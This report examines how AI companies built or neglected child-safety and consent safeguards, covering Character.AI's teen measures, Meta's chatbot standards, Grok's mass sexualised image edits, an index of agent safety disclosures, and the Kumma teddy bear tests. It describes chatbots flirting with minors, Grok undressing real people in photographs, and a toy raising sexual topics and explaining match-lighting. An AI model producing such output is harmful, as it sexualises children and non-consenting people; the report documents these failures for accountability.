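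- October 2024, crisis message and content limits. Character.AI announced them on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. They included a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline, tighter content limits for minors and better detection of talk about self-harm. The company linked to the announcement in a message of condolence to Sewell's family, as TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reported. Reporters at the news site Futurism then tried several suicide-themed chatbots and found that the pop-up rarely appeared, even when they urgently declared that they were suicidal. Weeks later it was hardly better. A few reporters' chats are not a systematic test, but an explicit declaration is the easiest case such a detector will ever face.

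- December 2024, a separate model for teenagers. Two families in Texas had just sued, one of them alleging that a chatbot had introduced their 17-year-old to self-harm. Character.AI said it had developed the new model in the past month to steer teenagers away from sensitive or suggestive replies, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). It also limited the editing of chatbots' replies, which had let users put words into a character's mouth for the model to build on. All users would get a reminder after an hour of chatting.

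- Early 2025, parental controls. The company promised these in December 2024. They would show parents how long a child spent on the service and which characters the child talked to most. As TechRadar described them, they would inform parents without restricting the child.

- October 29, 2025, notice that open-ended chat would end for under-18s. Until the change took effect, the company put other restrictions in place. eSafety lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers.

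- November 25, 2025, the end of open-ended chat for under-18s. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos and images, but no longer talk freely with characters. To find them, Character.AI combined age checks of its own with tools from the identity company Persona, according to the news site The Record.

Character.AI built its model for teenagers in about a month, so it could very probably have built one before Sewell died, though it is less certain that the model would have been good. Axios noted that it is hard to make a model safer when its purpose is to produce fiction. Characters in stories may threaten, seduce or despair, and a filter that blocked all of this would block most stories. After the December changes, some users complained that the characters had become too restricted and had lost their personality. The filter also has to distinguish a teenager writing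 a sad scene from one describing their own life, when both may use the same words.

Character.AI gave a different reason for ending the chats. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it cited regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concedes that content controls may not be enough. Apart from the reminders and time limits, every earlier protection concerned what a chatbot said or what parents could see. A teenager can become dependent on a character through thousands of harmless messages, none of which a filter would block. If dependence is the main danger, the useful safeguards are those that limit the relationship itself, and ending the chats is the bluntest of these.

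Character.AI had mixed motives for the ban. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company faced several suits accusing it of endangering children. The company could also bear to lose its users under 18, who made up about 10% of its 20 million users. That share presumably leaves out children who had entered an adult's birth date, whom a ban has the most trouble reaching. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the decision, while others asked how the company would verify ages.

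Character.AI had little time to show that the ban worked. Kentucky's attorney general sued in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots had endangered children, and Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that posed as licensed doctors. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs, possible legal liabilities and regulators' demands. Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and is hiring much of its staff, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group expects the technology to stay in use under licence and notes that no federal law requires chatbot companies to test for child safety, though some states now have laws on companion chatbots. The ban was Character.AI's own policy, so it would not automatically bind whoever uses the technology next.

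### Meta's written standards

In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" (Global News carried the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). In more than 200 pages, Meta told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The standards covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

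Under these standards, a chatbot could engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. It could also compliment a child's body, and one example involved an eight-year-old. But the standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta added that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed and called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexual role play between adults and minors, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned,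 and it declined to release the updated document.

The passages look more like a bad decision than a slip, because whoever wrote them had thought about where the limit should be, separating compliments from descriptions of sexual desirability and setting an age of 13. They could still have been an error, since a lawyer or an ethicist may have approved such a long document without studying each example. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025), a US senator, demanded every draft and version of the standards, the names of those who had approved them, and how long they had applied. Those records would largely settle whether the passages were an error.

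### The debate over teenagers inside Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in 2023 over child safety on its platforms. In January 2026 his office filed internal Meta messages about the AI characters, which became public on January 26. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) summarised the state's claim that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The full report appears in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), whose headline wrongly attributes the state's claim to a court.

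The messages cover about three months. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, which he did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block this.

In February an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. According to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to emphasise choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations.

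In March one employee wrote to another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. The two also wrote that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried in an undated email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for".

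Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. He said even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs should not be available to younger users and that adults should not create underage romantic characters. The messages support him on both points. But his reply, as Reuters quoted it, did not address the two decisions that matter most for teenagers, which were the parental controls and the plan to let teenagers have romantic chats that stopped short of explicit content. Both sides could therefore be right about the documents they stressed.

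The evidence that Zuckerberg turned down parental controls is fairly good but second-hand. The employees wrote at the time, when no lawsuit over the chatbots was in view, and had no obvious reason to invent the decision. But none of the messages cited comes from Zuckerberg himself, and managers sometimes invoke a chief executive's wishes to end an argument. The evidence also doesn't include his reasons. He may have thought the product safe enough, or feared that an off switch would drive users away. Meta certainly wanted people to return to its chatbots. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents on training the chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim of improving "re-engagement and user retention".

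Damon McCoy, a computer scientist, testified as an expert at the trial on February 16, 2026 that internal documents showed Meta had released its chatbots without proper testing (Hughes, 2026, *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*). The same day, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on a product that had failed Meta's tests and had not been released. If Meta held the product back because of those results, it is harder to explain why it released earlier chatbots without such tests.

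Soon after the standards became public, Meta began blocking conversations with teenagers about romance or self-harm, The Decoder (2025) reported. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to switch off their children's one-on-one chats with AI characters from early 2026, according to Ortutay (2025). The employees said Zuckerberg had rejected a similar control 19 months earlier. Technical difficulty does not explain the delay, because an off switch for one feature is among the simplest safeguards to build. Parents would still be unable to turn off the Meta AI assistant, which Meta said had age-appropriate protections by default.

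In January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose all access to the characters until a new version was ready. The pause also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age prediction software classified as teenagers, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fine Day Radio. The announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over its apps' effects on children, and days before the New Mexico messages became public. Character.AI's first changes had also coincided with a lawsuit. The timing suggests that legal pressure influenced both companies, though neither has said so.

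### A missing safeguard and a rule that allowed the harm

The table applies the categories used for ChatGPT. The dates are those on which the state of each safeguard is known.

| Company and safeguard | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI: separate model for teenagers, 2022 | Unplanned | The company said it developed the model in late 2024 |
| Character.AI: parental controls, 2022 | Unplanned | Earliest known plan from December 2024 |
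| Character.AI: filter for sexual content, 2022 | Ineffective | Families' allegations, never tried in court |
| Character.AI: crisis pop-up, October 2024 | Ineffective | Futurism's tests |
| Meta: parental controls, March 2024 | Declined | Employees' messages, second-hand on Zuckerberg's role |
| Meta: bar on romantic chat with teenagers, March 2024 | Declined | Employees' messages about planned romance chatbots |
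| Meta: bar on sexualised underage characters, April 2025 | Ineffective | Meta's admission about enforcement; a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found such characters |

It is generous to call some of Character.AI's gaps "unplanned", because a service that admitted 13-year-olds and offered emotionally expressive characters could expect some of those users to talk about suicide. Internal records could still change these entries, and Meta looks worse partly because a state obtained its emails.

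When nobody has built a safeguard, the other layers may still catch some of the harm. A tester who sees a chatbot flirting with a child will report it, and an engineer can treat the report as a bug. But a written rule that permits the conduct can disable all of these layers at once. Contractors who rate the model's answers by the rule will mark a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, so the training will not discourage it. A filter built to the same rule will let the reply through. A tester who notices the reply will find that the rule allows it, so a repair can start only if somebody is willing to challenge the rule.

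A bad rule is easier to change, and Meta deleted its passages within weeks of the first questions from Reuters. But deleting a rule does not retrain a model that was trained under it, and the staff who applied the rule must unlearn it too. This is a reason to ask for tests of the chatbots after such a change, as well as the new text.

### Were age limits enough?

Character.AI and Meta AI both had a minimum age of 13, so the age limit is no defence of either product where teenagers are concerned. Sewell was 14 and Juliana was 13, so both met Character.AI's minimum age. An age limit in the terms of service still has some value. Parents can see from it that a product is unsuitable for younger children, and it gives the company grounds to delete those children's accounts. OpenAI relied on a similar term when it answered the Raine family.

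The defence is stronger for younger children. Checking whether someone is 12 or 13 is hard, since children that age rarely have identity documents or much customer history. Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted this in the New Mexico case. He concluded in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, prevented him from ordering Meta to ask children for personal data, even to verify their age. The law also makes it harder for Meta to train software to recognise children.

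A company that cannot keep younger children out has more reason to make its chatbot safe for them. Meta knew that younger children got in. The judgment cites a 2023 US Surgeon General's advisory, which found that nearly 40% of children aged 8 to 12 used social media. Senator Markey wrote to Meta that the company supposedly barred children, yet its standards repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking with them. Those standards included a rule for a conversation with an eight-year-old, so Meta cannot easily say that it never expected one.

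The boundary at 18 matters more for romantic chat, and the judge thought age was much easier to check at that boundary. Most people near 18 can easily prove their age with a driving licence, a passport or a history of purchases. He ordered Meta to treat a user it believes to be under 18 as a minor until the user proves otherwise. However, no check on an account can establish who is using it at a given moment. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told *Time* in November 2025 that his six-year-old daughter used the app on his account, under his supervision.

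Biedscheid was more critical of the argument that users had misused the chatbots. Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evade its age checks and safety tools, he wrote, and then "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as intended. He found that mischievous and harmful use was foreseeable and "reasonably expected". This is a court's finding, unlike anything in the Garcia case, but it concerns what Meta should have expected of users. His findings on chatbots do not cover who rejected parental controls, so that account still depends on the employees' messages.

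The judgment, dated August 6, 2026, requires Meta to prevent under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The order sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Later in August, Meta settled with 51 other attorneys general. Torrez told Fortune (2026) that he had hoped the national agreement would match his state's direct ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors, but that it did not go as far.

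## Grok: limits on sexualised images added after release

The people at risk from Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were mainly those in photographs, whereas most of those at risk from ChatGPT, Character.AI and Meta AI were users of the products. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI then owned, began asking Grok to edit pictures of strangers to show them in bikinis, underwear or less. The women and children in these pictures had never agreed to Grok's terms and could not change its settings, so parental controls and crisis messages do not protect them. They depend on limits to what Grok will produce and whose pictures it will edit, and xAI added the most important of these limits after the images had spread.

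### The first weeks, day by day

Users were getting Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie before the release of the feature that made this misuse widely known. It dates back to at least May 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported it. Outsiders have to infer which limits were in place in December 2025. X's rules banned non-consensual nudity, and the pictures on X mostly stopped short of full nudity, so a filter was probably blocking the most explicit requests. Users could still alter a picture of a stranger to show them in a bikini.

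- December 29. Use of Grok's image tools took off shortly after Musk announced that X users could edit any posted image with one click, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

- December 31. Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, against 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for The New York Times.

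- January 2. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors. A post from Grok's account mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and urgent repairs, according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its maker knows, but by now anyone at xAI who opened X could see the problem. The same day, Musk posted that he couldn't stop laughing at a picture of a toaster in a bikini.

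- January 6. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

- January 8 or 9 (accounts differ). X limited image requests to paying subscribers. The limit covered only public replies to Grok's account. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in its app, TechSpot reported, and Grok's separate app did not change at all. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quoted critics who called the step "insulting" and "not effective".

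- January 10 and 11. Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok. Both restored access within about three weeks.

- January 14. X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well as free users. It also blocked all users from generating such images through Grok on X in countries where they are illegal, according to DW. Musk invited users to try to break the moderation.

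- January 15. Of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had found in its sample, 29% were still online, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported. Blocking new images does not remove old ones.

The subscriber limit was crude but greatly reduced the number of images. The January 14 block also worked on the requests it targeted. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

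In a later Reuters investigation, Grok produced sexualised images even after users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of famous women made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some were stylised, while others looked like photographs. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it, apparently because xAI or X removed it.

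### How many images Grok made

Several groups tried to measure the surge in sexualised images from Grok. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025), produced for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, analysed the first days of the surge, and The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate covered its peak. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites a one-day count. The Guardian reported on a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin who had studied users' requests instead of the resulting images.

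| Source | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 images, from a total of 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000, from a total of 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised; 0.5%, or about 23,000, were sexualised images of children |
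| Illinois Attorney General, citing another analysis | 24 hours in early January | Images generated by Grok | About 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour |
| The Guardian | Around the turn of the year | About 500 posts | Nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of three million is the best known. Its sampling error is small because it is based on 20,000 random images. The usual 95% margin on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images in the total. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

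Classification errors add further uncertainty to the estimate of three million. The researchers used an AI tool with an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision (P, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) and recall (R, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags), using the formula F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The true total is the counted total multiplied by P/R. If both rates are 95%, the false alarms and misses cancel out and the total is still three million. At the extremes consistent with this score, one rate is 100% and the other about 90%, which gives a true total of 2.7 or 3.3 million.

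The definition matters more than either error because it included any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. The researchers did not have the prompts or the original photographs, so they said they could not tell how many images were made without consent or whether the originals were already sexualised. Three million is therefore a count of images and a poor guide to the number of victims. The Trinity College sample does address consent, but it is small and its posts may not have been typical.

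Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That number is the middle of a range, and it covers images of children in swimwear, so it does not follow the legal definition of such material. The researchers also took steps to avoid viewing illegal material, which may have lowered their count.

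Musk said in January that he was not aware of "any naked underage images" from Grok. His statement is compatible with the Center's count but harder to reconcile with AI Forensics' findings outside X. A week earlier, WIRED had reported that almost a tenth of about 800 items recovered from Grok's website and app showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. The large counts cover only images posted on X, nearly all from before the first restriction, so they don't measure how much Grok made in private or how much the later limits reduced it.

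### Whether xAI could have blocked the edits before launch

xAI's own conduct is the best evidence that it could have. It put a block on revealing edits of real people into service 16 days after use of the editing feature took off, in the middle of a crisis. The block had holes, and a better one might have taken months. But even the leaky version stopped most of the bikini requests that made up so much of the flood.

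Microsoft had already faced this problem in January 2024, when sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and had tightened its image generator in response. In June 2026, ChatGPT and Claude immediately refused the kind of request that Grok accepted, according to InternetUA. That comparison came half a year after the launch, so it is only indirect evidence of what rivals had in place in December 2025.

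A class action filed in January 2026 alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not use standard methods to remove sexual and abusive content from its training data (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). If that is true, xAI left out a model-level safeguard. Adding it later requires new training, which is much slower than changing the filters on requests and results.

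The DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* asked X to let users control whether Grok may edit what they post, an even simpler safeguard that needs no image recognition. If X had blocked such edits by default, users could not have altered a stranger's photograph on X with one click, but people whose pictures somebody else had uploaded would still have been unprotected.

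Strict limits can block legitimate requests. A filter cannot detect consent, so it may wrongly refuse a shop that sells swimwear or a person editing their own holiday photograph. There is still reason to start with a strict limit and relax it as evidence comes in, because a shop can wait for a better filter, while a picture that has spread online cannot be recalled. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, called the misuse "all too predictable", LegalReader reported, and the reports from May 2025 support his view.

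### Who decided, and xAI's defence

Very little is public about how xAI approved the feature. Vergnolle, citing internal documents reported by The Washington Post, writes that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Others at xAI or X may have worked on filters and moderation, but a team of three could not have tested an image editor for a whole social network very carefully.

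The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess the risks of their services. X had produced three annual reports on those risks, but according to Vergnolle it did not assess Grok in any of them. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Virginia's attorney general alleges that Grok's safeguards were deliberately weak. In a complaint quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the state claims that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from its competitors. It also says the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. No court has tested these claims. Musk's posts show that he knew of the trend by December 31 and found it funny, but not what he had decided about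 the filters.

xAI's argument for permissive settings is creative freedom. It advertised the spicy mode as an expansion of that freedom, and Musk has said that Grok may allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film. For invented adult characters this is a reasonable position, and many adults would prefer such a tool to one that refuses. But an actor in an R-rated film has agreed to appear in it. The argument gives no reason to let users undress a real person, and xAI could have kept the spicy mode for fiction while blocking edits of photographs.

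The company blames users for the abuse. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a November 2026 statement in which X said that people had broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly. This may be true of the most explicit material, which is what the statement addresses. It does not fit what happened on X in January, when people made plain requests in public and Grok's account posted the resulting pictures. The effective block also came 12 days after the account posted about lapses.

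In July, xAI sued a user it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. It also reports such cases to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. But Harrison Dupré writes that the center has said the reports almost always lack key information, which makes more than 90% of them useless.

| Safeguard | State | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Block on revealing edits of real people, December 2025 | Declined | Virginia's allegation; unplanned if nobody at xAI had proposed it |
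| Control over whether Grok may edit one's posts, December 2025 | Unplanned | No known plan at launch |
| Limit to paying subscribers, January 8 or 9 | Partial | Other ways of editing stayed open to free users |
| Block on revealing edits, January 14 | Partial | Grok's app and website were exempt |
| Filters in Grok Imagine, June 2026 | Ineffective | WIRED's findings |
| Reports to the child protection center | Ineffective | The center's statement, second-hand |

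### Investigations and lawsuits in late 2026

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12 and has not reached a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on October 14, says the case now focuses on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom had also found that some unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. However, British law does not let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X's January limits did not cover that service either.

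The European Commission had not reached a decision in its investigation by December 3, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban was more necessary than enforcing existing law. In Paris, prosecutors searched X's offices in February and summoned Musk to an April hearing, which he did not attend.

Canada's privacy commissioner has come closest to an official judgment on the launch itself. In preliminary findings from June, summarised by InternetUA, the commissioner said xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in adequate protections from the start. The commissioner also saw no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked.

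In the United States, California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, and 35 attorneys general demanded further action a week later. Private suits followed, including one by three teenagers in Tennessee. In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, only some of which concern Grok.

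Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok on November 23. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suits as the first by states against the company over the chatbot. They accuse SpaceX of failing to stop the images and of misleading consumers about Grok's safety. If the suits go ahead, the states can demand the internal records that would show whether xAI removed a working safeguard or never built one.

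## What the makers of thirty AI agents disclose about safeguards

The chatbots covered so far drew attention because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to what companies normally do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* instead covers 30 agents selected for their prominence and records what their developers had made public. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 pieces of safety information about these agents and found nothing for 135 of those pieces. Most of these agents run on a model from another company, so it is often unclear which company is responsible for which safeguard.

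### How the researchers chose and documented the agents

The researchers started with 95 candidates, which they found by asking AI research tools for the most significant agents and checking the answers against existing lists. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, act on a computer and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and general-purpose, which ruled out agents built only for legal work, for example. The last requirement was importance, which an agent could meet through heavy search traffic, a large following among programmers, or a developer that was either worth at least $1 billion or prominent in certain industry safety initiatives.

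Thirty agents qualified. Twelve are chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five operate a browser, phone or computer for the user. The other 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents (1,350 entries), including price, legal owner, approval steps, stop controls and outside testing. Each researcher filled in the same fields for every agent, and a colleague reviewed each entry. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no tests of their own. On December 12, 2025, they sent the companies the draft entries and asked for corrections by January 11. Only 23% replied, and four of 30 gave substantive comments.

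The entries describe the agents as they were on December 31, 2025, so agents released or improved this year may look quite different. The researchers have corrected the Index since then but have not published a new edition, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* still calls it a snapshot of the end of 2025. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 198 empty entries and known security incidents or concerns for five agents. A later version of the paper has 227 empty entries and eight such agents. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference in June.

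### What developers left out

Developers disclosed far less about safety than about other topics. In the eight safety fields, 56% of entries were empty, compared with about 8% in the other 37.

The eight fields cover guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, third-party testing, performance benchmarks, programmes for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Up to 22 of the 135 gaps are in the incidents field and may mean that there were no incidents to report. Without that field, at least 54% of the safety entries would still be empty.

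The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, no information on third-party testing for 23, and no documented guardrails for nine. Nine agents had published scores on tests of their abilities, often without any safety results.

Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even this count may be too high. The Index's entry for Claude Code cites a section on agent misuse in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. In a case study in the same paper, Staufer and colleagues list only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards. The researchers counted 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and the developers of nine had disclosed no safety evaluation of the agent itself.

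| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser, phone and computer agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Individual agents vary widely around these averages. The researchers found information in all eight safety fields for Claude Code, but in only one field each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. The order of the bottom two groups is uncertain. Browser agents did slightly worse than business platforms in the February figures, and with only five browser agents, a single entry changes their result by 2.5 percentage points.

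Consumer agents usually have some built-in safeguards. ChatGPT Agent, for example, requires the user's approval at checkout and works on a virtual computer with limited network access. Some browser agents require much less approval.

Business platforms tend to let the customer choose which guardrails to use. Seven of the 13 business platforms had documented options for guardrails but no sandbox. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, an agent's actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot publishes security certificates and mentions that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but gives no methods or results. Such certificates mainly cover data protection and provide little information about how an agent will treat someone who contacts a shop for a refund. That person cannot see which optional guardrails the shop turned on and may not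 know that the shop is using an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

### What the Index cannot show

A safeguard may exist even if its entry is empty. A company may withhold the details to keep them from attackers, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the researchers covered. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework, but the researchers caution that the others may have frameworks they don't publish. A company with a good sandbox could have said so by answering the researchers' email, so silence is slight evidence that it lacks one. But companies ignore many such emails, and the invitation to respond ran over the end-of-year holidays.

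A completed entry doesn't prove that a safeguard works. Character.AI's crisis pop-up would have counted as documented on the day the company announced it, although reporters found that it rarely appeared. Claude Code has the fullest record in the Index, and its entry for known incidents lists a cyber-espionage campaign. The Index is much better evidence of what a customer or regulator could learn about the agents at the end of 2025 than of how safe they were.

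### Safeguards inherited from a model's supplier

Nearly all 30 agents use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A company that builds on another company's model normally reaches it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The company gets the refusals trained into the model, but mostly not the filters, age checks, crisis messages and standing instructions in the supplier's own app.

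Suppliers also differ in which safeguards they apply by default. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) notes that OpenAI offers developers its moderation filter as a separate service, while Google's interface applies a child-safety filter automatically. A company that switches suppliers can therefore lose a safeguard without changing anything else in its product.

Leon Staufer, who led the Index, told the University of Cambridge that developers often "tick the AI safety box" with information about the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it. The Index's findings on what developers publish support this, but don't show whether developers believe the model supplier's protections are enough or have nothing else to report.

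One advantage of depending on three families of models is that testing a few models thoroughly provides information about many products. But if a supplier releases a less safe version, all the products that use it may become less safe at once.

### The Kumma teddy bear

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested toys that use AI to talk with children. One was Kumma, a $99 plush bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose other models. OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it let other companies build children's toys on its models.

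When the testers asked briefly about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to give some information and then change the subject. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour, its limits on sexual content broke down. After a tester mentioned one sexual term, the bear explained it in detail, asked about the tester's preferences and later brought up new sexual topics itself. OpenAI had admitted three months earlier that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so the fault may have come from the OpenAI model that FoloToy used.

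The testers acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, so their results don't show how often children heard such answers. But when a bear raises sexual topics by itself, a child could hear about them with less prompting than the testers used.

The bear was running a model from Mistral, rather than OpenAI's, when it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Press coverage often missed this. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), for example, linked OpenAI's response partly to advice about igniting matches.

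Two other toys did better in long conversations. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot, stayed within its limits. The robot Miko 3 forgot most of what a user had said within a few messages, which made it duller but safer because conversations had little chance to drift. It still told a user whose age was set to five where to find matches. The testers could not establish exactly which models these toys used, though Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the product around the model made the difference.

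Before the test results came out, OpenAI told PIRG that its policies required developers to "keep minors safe". It also said it monitored use of its models and gave developers some tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG could not tell whether developers had to use those tools. FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not advertise strong guardrails on its website. FoloToy's public statements do not show whether it relied on OpenAI's protections.

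Both companies acted within days of publication. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, said the company had withdrawn Kumma and all its other AI toys and was conducting a safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). About a week later, the bear was back on sale with what FoloToy described as stronger protections, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*.

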